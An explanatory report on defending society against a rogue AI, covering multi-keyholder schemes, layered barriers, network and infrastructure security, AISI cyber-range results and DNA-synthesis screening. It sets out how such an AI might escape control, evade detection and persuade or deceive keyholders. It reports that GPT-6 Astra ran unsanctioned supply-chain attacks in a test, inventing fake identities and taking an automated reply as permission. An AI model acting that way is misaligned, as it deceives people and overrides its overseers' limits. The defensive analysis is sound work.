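Still, giving to charity is very different from handing over the key to a dam. A donor breaks no rule by saying yes, while a keyholder knowingly breaks one and may go to prison for it. The threefold figure is also of little use for judging keyholders without a starting rate, since three times a tiny chance is still a small one. On the other hand, a rogue AI could study a keyholder for months, then offer a fortune or threaten a child, which canvassers don't do. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment only had to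 refuse, and many of them failed.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose multi-party authorisation, where several people must approve an action before it can happen, and shared-secret schemes, where several people must combine their shares to recover a key. A simple shared-secret scheme uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. Alice draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, then gives Bob the point (1, 11) and Carol the point (2, 15). Together they can redraw the line and read off the 7. Bob can't do it alone, because a line through his one point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use a finite set of numbers, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. Alice can require three or more people to recover the key by using a suitable curve instead of a line.

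Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 20% chance of winning over any one keyholder, independently of the others. If it needs two particular keyholders, its chance falls to 4%, and if it needs three, to 0.8%. But organisations usually hand out spare key shares in case someone is ill. If any two of five keyholders can act, the AI's chance rises to 26%, which is higher than if one person held the key alone. Requiring three of the five lowers it to about 6%. These figures assume that nobody reports being approached. If the people who refuse do report it, each extra keyholder adds another chance to catch the AI.

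The assumption of independence also may not hold, because the AI would try to make the keyholders fail together. One forged emergency order might convince all of them, or the AI might imitate one keyholder's voice to persuade the next. In AISI's tests in July 2026, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. A second approval adds little if both keyholders see the same forged evidence, but much more if they meet face to face or check the request through different channels.

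### Five barriers in a row

Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each layer of defence to slow the attacker or use up its computing power or energy, and to give people another chance to notice it, though they don't expect any single control to hold. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these layers could help.

At each barrier, suppose that every attempt succeeds with chance s, and that defenders catch the AI with chance d. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI tries again. It gets through on the first attempt with chance s, on the second with chance (1 − s − d) × s, and so on. Adding these up gives:

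P(pass) = s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s / (s + d)

If s is 0.2 and d is 0.1, the AI passes a barrier two-thirds of the time and five in a row 13% of the time. If better engineering cuts s to 0.05, it passes one barrier a third of the time and all five 0.4% of the time. A fourfold cut in s therefore reduces the AI's chance of passing all five barriers by a factor of 32.

| Success per attempt (s) | Caught per attempt (d) | Passes one barrier | Passes all five |
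|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Only the ratio of s to d matters, so quadrupling the chance of catching the AI helps exactly as much as making the barrier four times harder. Without detection, a patient attacker eventually gets through any barrier except one like the 256-bit key, where s is so small that an attacker who has to guess runs out of time and energy first. A more intelligent AI would probably also be stealthier. If it cut d from 0.1 to 0.01, its chance of passing the five harder barriers would rise from 0.4% to 40%.

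An AI that can copy itself also gets more than one try. If it makes twenty independent tries, and catching one doesn't alert the defenders facing the others, its chance of at least one success rises from 0.4% to about 8%. With a thousand tries it rises to 98%. If the tries instead come one after another, and the first capture leads every defender to close the route, the chance stays at 0.4%, because the first try either succeeds or leads to a capture that stops the rest. Against an attacker with many copies, a shared alarm can therefore help more than another barrier.

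An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and wiping the agents' messages interrupted their communication only briefly. In the model, "caught" has to mean that defenders stopped the AI and fixed the weakness it used. They are more likely to do both if they have agreed beforehand who does what. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols.

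The model also multiplies the five chances together, which is only right if the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI knows of one flaw that opens all five, perhaps because they run the same operating system or have the same administrator. Its chance of getting through all five is then at least 10%, however strong the barriers are otherwise, and a sixth barrier with the same flaw would hardly change that. Barriers from different suppliers, with different designs and different staff, are less likely to fail together, but they cost more to maintain and each product adds flaws of its own.

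Nobody knows the values of s and d for a superintelligent attacker. The full RAND paper claims that defenders can reliably make AIvan's chance of success vanishingly small. Under the model, this requires barriers that are hard to pass, closely watched and different from one another. Most real systems fall short on at least one of these.

### Broken air gaps, slow upgrades and new science

The earlier commentary on RAND's work, which asked whether anyone can protect so many targets, also doubts that the safeguards themselves would work, partly because many already fail against people. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed an air gap, meaning it reached a network physically separated from the outside world. A person can carry a secret out of a Faraday cage, and limiting how much data can leave a system does little good if the AI only needs to send a few words. The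 commentary therefore rejects RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards against people might be enough to keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these attacks went around the underlying limits without breaking them. An air gap stops signals on a network cable, but not an infected memory stick in someone's pocket. Plants can inspect or ban memory sticks, just as users of one-time pads can make sure nobody prints a page twice. This reply is fair, but it concedes a lot, because most of any real system consists of software, suppliers and staff, and there are no theorems about those. The limits can make a few routes very secure and push the attacker towards the rest, where the defence depends on how well people follow procedures.

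Time is another problem. RAND acknowledges that engineers would have to evaluate security repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years, according to the commentary. How much that matters depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes months, most of the work will be unfinished when it is needed, so the order of the work matters as much as the total. Gruetzemacher proposes starting immediately with the easiest improvements, which don't depend on solving alignment or agreeing to slow AI development. Some of them, such as a second approval for dangerous commands, need new rules more than new equipment. He doesn't know which organisation could manage the whole effort, which would start with a list of every condition necessary for people to regain control.

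The hardest objection is that an AI might discover something as unexpected as the atomic bomb once was, or build up a presence in space and steer a large object towards the Earth. Cryptography wouldn't help against either. There is a good reply for secrets, since new physics might help an AI steal a pad but can't extract information that IVLW doesn't contain. The reply is weaker for cities and people. A new weapon usually takes experiments, materials and factories as well as ideas, and these take time and leave traces that people can look for. *From AGI to ASI* includes incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement among the limits on any superintelligence, so an AI couldn't do all its science by thought alone. But the need for physical work only slows the AI down and makes it easier to notice. A threat model can't include an attack that nobody has imagined, and the RAND argument is strongest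 where the defender knows exactly what needs protecting.

Even good safeguards would need trustworthy people at every target, and an AI might need only one successful attack to coerce everyone else. The commentary's author would be more hopeful if governments began with the most dangerous targets. They could give fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and the controls of vital infrastructure, and increase the number of people an AI would have to persuade to misuse them. They could also track how good AI systems are becoming at manipulation, so that they know when two keyholders are no longer enough.

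## Can networks and critical infrastructure be secured against AI attackers?

Breaking into other people's computers is a likely first move for a rogue AI, because a single administrator's password may give it access to a manufacturer's bank logins, cloud account and plant controls. The AI can attempt this without a body or a legal identity, and it can target thousands of organisations at once.

Defenders have to stop a rogue AI from taking over networks faster than people can regain control of them, and from reaching the systems that run dangerous equipment. They don't have to keep it out of every computer, since society already copes with criminals controlling a great many hacked machines.

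### Where defenders can stop an intrusion

In many intrusions, the attacker finds a program that answers messages from the internet, then uses a software flaw or a stolen password to run commands on the computer that runs it. The attacker then collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine until it controls an account that can change anything on the network.

The cheapest defence is to take programs off the public internet. Specialised search engines list programs that can be reached from the internet, so an attacker can quickly find thousands of copies of a vulnerable one. If a company puts the program behind a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only users who have logged in, strangers can't send it anything and its flaws are much harder to exploit. But the VPN itself must be reachable from the internet, and it has flaws of its own. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy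 systems to study attackers, began tracking one internet address in early July 2026 because someone was using it to attack products from Palo Alto, Citrix and SonicWall, which all sell equipment meant to protect networks.

Strong identity checks make stolen passwords less useful. With a passkey, the user's phone or laptop holds a secret key and uses it to sign a fresh random number from the website at each login. The signature works only for the genuine web address, so even a very persuasive AI that lures an employee to a fake login page gets nothing it can use to log in. Passkeys don't help if the AI already controls the laptop, or if it talks the IT help desk into registering a new device.

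In many companies, a Microsoft product called Active Directory records who may log in where. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), a thesis, treats these permissions as a graph that an attacker can travel along. For example, a help-desk worker may be able to reset the password of a server manager, who may in turn be able to log in to a machine that holds a senior administrator's credentials. Permissions that look harmless individually can thus lead from the help desk to control of the whole network. The thesis cites a finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to the most powerful accounts and resources. Defenders can cut such a path by removing a permission, or place decoys along it that set off an alarm.

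Segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can send only approved kinds of message to another. In an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an attacker that takes over one can attack the other 999 directly. If the network has twenty segments of 50, the attacker can attack only 49 directly and has to get through a guarded gateway to reach the rest. Segmentation weakens over time because each useful connection between segments requires an exception, and companies add exceptions for years without removing the old ones.

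Patching removes security flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, not days. The agency also wants them to monitor continuously for intruders, practise isolating and restoring compromised systems, and disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice is new.

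### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

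In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. The range had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, so these results showed only that AI could take over a small, badly protected network once it was inside.

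AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with three separate Active Directory systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Nobody had planted a way in, and the agent had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research network.

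Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (at 95% confidence), but an attacker that can try again hardly needs a higher rate.

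| Model | Range | Completed attacks | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. At $168 each, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Even if real networks were so much harder that only one attempt in a hundred worked, about ten would succeed, at a cost of about $17,000 each. A single ransom payment could cover that many times over. A low success rate therefore protects an individual organisation much better than it protects society.

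The models also worked differently from those AISI had tested on earlier ranges. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. Defences that detect known attack methods may miss one that an agent has just invented.

### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. This makes the test unrealistically easy compared with what a criminal using OpenAI's public service would face, but it may be realistic for a rogue AI. Some of the most important safeguards are filters that the developer runs separately from the model, and a copy running on someone else's servers would not have them.

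More importantly, Zero Energy had no security team. Its protective software worked automatically, but nobody investigated alerts or disconnected machines during the 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Haigh says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.

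A misconfigured router also made the test easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outer computers. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's own review missed the mistake, even though the network was small, new and built by specialists for the test. A company with thousands of devices and a decade of hurried changes probably has more mistakes like it.

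Some evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking into systems than at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. The average success rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 85% for Sol and 100% for Astra, while the rate for evading detection was 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets in these tests, which seems at odds with OpenAI's decision to place it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one of the two ways a model can reach this level is to devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits that description fairly well, so the disagreement may largely be about how well defended a target must be to count as hardened.

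If AI attackers remain noisy, a good security team that reacts in time has a chance to catch them at every step. Few organisations have skilled staff watching overnight, but AI agents could do this work. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks that an attacker had already entered, and in one arrangement the defenders kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets. The simulated company network had only about 20 machines, so the result may not carry over to a large organisation, where unusual but legitimate activity is common. A defending agent also needs permission to lock accounts and disconnect servers, which would make it an attractive target for a rogue AI.

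### The PaperCut attacks

On 31 August 2026, an attacker who probably spoke Russian used AI agents to exploit two flaws in PaperCut, printer-management software used by schools and companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports GreyNoise's findings. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's server in under four hours, and had full administrator rights over a network two hours later. The agents compromised at least 440 copies of PaperCut at 395 organisations in 48 countries. They compromised 11 of those organisations within 26 seconds.

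A print server can be a valuable target because it often belongs to the organisation's Active Directory system and PaperCut runs with very high privileges by default. At a US high school, the agents went from first access to control of the network in seven minutes. Even a human security team that spotted them immediately could have been too late to stop them.

Yet the agents reached this level of control at only 12 of the 395 organisations, about 3%. They harvested credentials from 280 victims and deeper system secrets from 147. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* reports that a web firewall blocked one attempt, and that weak or overly generous permissions helped the agents elsewhere. Ordinary defences apparently still mattered, but the count may also be low partly because the agents had to wait for their operator, which a rogue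 AI wouldn't have to do. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that nothing further happened at several victims for days because the operator had not given new instructions.

The agents also ignored some of their instructions. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Most of their methods were not new. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation, found familiar techniques that AI had turned into a process one operator could repeat across hundreds of targets.

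PaperCut's developer had released emergency patches around the time the campaign began. A patch protects those who install it, but attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find out what the developer fixed. In an assessment of the AI threat up to 2027, the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

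Suppose administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers every three days, which would be quick by most standards. Four hours after the patch comes out, about 96% of the servers are still vulnerable (0.5 raised to the power 4/72). After a month only 0.1% are, but an attacker that works in hours has already reached the servers that were patched late and may have left itself another way in. Automatic updates can close most of this gap, but they also send a faulty or malicious update to everyone at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

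### Buterin's case for the defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of AI takeover, Vitalik Buterin argues that cybersecurity will eventually favour defence strongly. He reasons that developers will be able to run the best bug-finding AI on their own code before they release it, so attackers with the same AI will find nothing left to exploit.

A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each AI review has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. If the developer fixes what each review finds, ten reviews leave an average of about 0.1 flaws (100 × 0.5^10). The developer can do this before any attacker sees the program, and usually has the source code and design documents. An attacker normally has an advantage because it needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all, but finding them all becomes realistic when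 searching takes little enough effort.

The calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding each flaw. If the developer's model can't recognise five of the flaws, it will miss them however many times it reviews the code, and an attacker with a better model may find them. Buterin's argument therefore requires defenders to have AI at least roughly as good as the attacker's. It also requires someone to fix every flaw correctly without adding new ones.

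The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested how well AI systems could find and fix software flaws. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help on widely used open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted. AI could therefore already repair most of the inserted flaws it found, at a price many software projects could afford, but such flaws may be easier to find than the subtle ones that survive years of human review.

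Newer models have found far more vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious ones, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source maintainers early access to the model so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was preparing a trusted-access programme for defenders and had begun private tests of Aardvark, an agent that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. Government teams are also using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

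These programmes support Buterin's claim about well-funded developers and new releases, but they are weaker evidence about everyone else. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may receive a hundred valid reports in a week and have one evening to deal with them. In its assessment, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large number that don't. A rogue AI could collect its resources from the systems that fall behind, without attacking the others.

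### Memory-safe languages and mathematical proof

Developers can also choose tools that rule out certain flaws from the start, instead of having to find them one by one. Many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in handling memory, which are easy to make in older languages such as C and C++. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was one such mistake. A browser could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. If an attacker sent one letter but claimed it was 64,000 letters long, the server returned the letter followed by whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

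A memory-safe language, such as Rust, checks that a program reads and writes memory only where it should, so an attempt to read or write elsewhere produces an error. Google has written much of Android's new code in such languages, and says that the share of Android's vulnerabilities that come from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, because new code tends to contain the most flaws. But memory safety doesn't protect against stolen passwords, badly configured routers, or programs that let any user delete the database.

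Formal verification goes further. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. For the Heartbleed server, the specification could state that a reply never contains more than the sender's message did, and a proof would show that this holds for every message and every claimed length.

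The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. Researchers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. DARPA later paid engineers to put it into an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who began with control of the camera software could not reach the flight controls, and power stations and water plants need the same kind of separation.

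Formal verification is rare because it takes so much labor. seL4 has under 10,000 lines of code, and building it and proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, an operating system with 30 million lines would take 60,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that labor, and because a small, simple program can check a finished proof, defenders could use a proof from an AI they don't trust. They couldn't rely on the same AI's report that it had found no flaws in the code, since a misaligned model might leave out a flaw so that it could exploit it later.

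Even when software is proven to meet its specification, people still have to get the specification right. A valve controller may be proven to accept commands only from authorised operators, but that won't help if an AI has taken over an operator's computer. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in how processors speed up their work that let programs extract secrets from one another even when the software was correct.

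### Attacks through trusted software

An attacker that can't find a flaw in a piece of software can try to add one. Most companies build their products from open-source components that strangers maintain. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into one of these components, and its users then install the code themselves.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. AISI says it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but the figure for Astra was 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly found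 a problem. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters, and says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Astra would do on the real internet, although agents in AISI's July tests had tried a similar attack on a real project.

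In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressured the maintainer to accept help. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. An AI could run hundreds of such identities at once, each spending years winning a maintainer's trust.

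Supply-chain attacks weaken Buterin's argument, because a project may ignore an AI reviewer's correct report of malicious code if many fake experts dispute it. Projects can require approval from people whose identities they have checked. They can also have several parties compile the program separately and compare the results to reveal whether someone has tampered with one of the copies. But these checks take time, and the NCSC wants patches installed within hours. A sensible compromise is to apply urgent fixes immediately to internet-facing systems and delay updates to isolated control systems until others have tried them.

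### Old equipment and manual control

Securing software before release does not protect equipment already in use, such as a pump controller that a utility installed in 2005. Operational technology often stays in service for decades, its manufacturer may no longer exist, and installing a patch can mean stopping the plant. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, lists legacy infrastructure among the obstacles to better cyber resilience.

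Sometimes the weakness is in the design, so there is no bug to patch. Modbus, a common communication protocol for industrial equipment, dates from 1979 and in its basic form cannot check who sent a command. A controller using it will open a valve for anyone who sends a valid instruction, so defenders must ensure that only authorized computers can send one.

The usual solution is to separate the control network from the office network, but the two rarely stay completely apart because managers want production figures and engineers want to work from their desks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tests a system of AI defence agents on simulated networks modelled on industrial security standards. In these networks, the control equipment is physically isolated except for one gateway to the engineering network, so an attacker that takes over the office can concentrate on that gateway. AISI's range for operational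 technology, Cooling Tower, also has an office side, where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. A later version of the model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending it.

If the plant only needs to send information out, it can use a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on the inside and a receiver on the outside. Production figures can leave, but no command can come back, even if the office software has a flaw, because the plant's side has no receiver. The plant loses remote maintenance, which is a problem for a small utility whose nearest specialist is hours away.

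Engineers can also limit what a hacked controller can do. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computer commands. Some digital safety systems have a physical key that blocks reprogramming when it is in the right position. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant whose staff had left the key in the position that allows reprogramming. The attack failed only because they made a mistake that shut the plant down.

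Manual control is the last layer of defense. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring supply within hours. They could do this because the utilities still had switches that worked by hand and people who knew how to use them, which a more automated grid might lack. Manual recovery also takes longer when more sites fail together. Ten crews that need an hour per substation can restore ten in an hour, but a hundred would take them ten hours, and longer if the AI keeps interfering with their phones. Defenders should therefore worry more about one product that controls thousands of sites than about any single site.

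Infrastructure owners often have little reason to pay for protective measures, because most of the losses from a long power cut fall on other people. Regulation can change that. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government says its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will strengthen protections for critical services, including the health service and the energy system.

### How long defenders have

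The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and can watch for misuse. Defenders with access to these models have some time to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay at 4 to 7 months. AISI compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which performed less well.

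GPT-6.2 Astra was released in mid-November 2026, so a delay of 4 to 7 months would bring comparable open models between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Haigh uses a figure of 4 to 6 months and also expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. The comparison also rests on two open models, and AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

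Defenders would also keep improving in the meantime. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and April's models exceeded that trend. If the trend merely continued, a lag of 4 to 7 months between the best closed and open models would mean the closed ones could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. That lead would help defenders with access to a closed model, but it would do little for organizations that don't update their systems, such as a school with an outdated print server.

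Within a few months, organizations can take unnecessary programs off the internet, issue passkeys, remove dangerous permissions, install existing patches and find out which pumps and breakers still work by hand. Replacing a country's industrial controllers or rewriting its operating systems takes longer, so the oldest equipment will have to rely on network separation and mechanical limits for years.

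The delay also applies only to a rogue AI that starts from an open-weight model. One that escaped from a leading developer might be more capable than any model on sale, since developers test and use their models internally before releasing them. Most of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet released. If so, defenders would be searching their code with a weaker model than the attacker's, which would contradict the most important assumption in Buterin's argument. A data diode or a relief valve would work just as well against the more capable AI.

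## Can biological weapons be kept out of a rogue AI's reach, or made to fail?

Network defenses such as data diodes can't stop a pathogen, which copies itself inside each person it infects and spreads from them to others. A small quantity could therefore kill many people, or frighten governments into obeying, without factories, missiles or robots. This makes biological weapons attractive to a power-seeking AI that controls few machines.

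Defenders can try to deny the AI the materials and laboratories it would need to make a pathogen. They can also prepare buildings, hospitals and vaccine makers so that an outbreak dies out or does much less damage. Preparation works even if nobody knows who made the pathogen, and it helps against natural pandemics too.

### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

AI can already do some of the design work. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 *Science* published a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. But someone still has to build what the AI designs, and laboratory work involves many steps that are hard to learn from text.

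In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners complete that work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease.

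Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

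The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The models are also old. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 2026 models they checked were more accurate. If the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill, better advice would have made little difference, but newer models can fix bad advice. We therefore can't use the 5.2% figure to estimate what a novice would achieve with a model from late 2026, and the improvement in accuracy doesn't show how many more novices would finish.

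Developers' own results from 2026 don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that models still fall short in places, but the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can produce such data. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, Hindustan Times reports, but people still had to keep the laboratory running.

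A rogue AI wouldn't have to depend on beginners like Hong's novices, because it could hire experienced technicians who believe they work for an ordinary company. But the trial provided the building, equipment and materials, which a rogue AI would have to obtain from people who might refuse.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the laboratory sends. Synthesis screening means checking these orders before shipping them. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the company checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The company then fills, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and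 a physical capability.

The customer check matters most when the sequence is ambiguous, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous viruses. It is also the part of screening that an AI is best equipped to defeat by deception. The AI could invent a research institute, much as an agent in AISI's tests invented supporters for its malicious code. A supplier would have to confirm the buyer's identity through a channel the buyer doesn't control, such as a known phone number at a real university.

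Keeping records of orders helps when screening misses a dangerous one. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which calls for mandatory screening in the United States, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat to its source, even if no single order had looked suspicious. It adds that people who know they can be traced are less likely to try. An AI behind a shell company may not care about being traced, but its human helpers probably would, and the records could lead police to the laboratory.

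Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. Researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups responded in the mid-2000s by developing screening software for DNA companies, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many of the largest suppliers now screen every order, though no law requires it. Responsible companies bear costs that careless competitors avoid, which is one reason they want a law that covers everyone. DNA manufacturers signed FAI's 2026 letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

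### Where screening is binding

The United States has gone furthest, though only for research that the federal government funds. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes an earlier version of the policy, which required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, and the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026.

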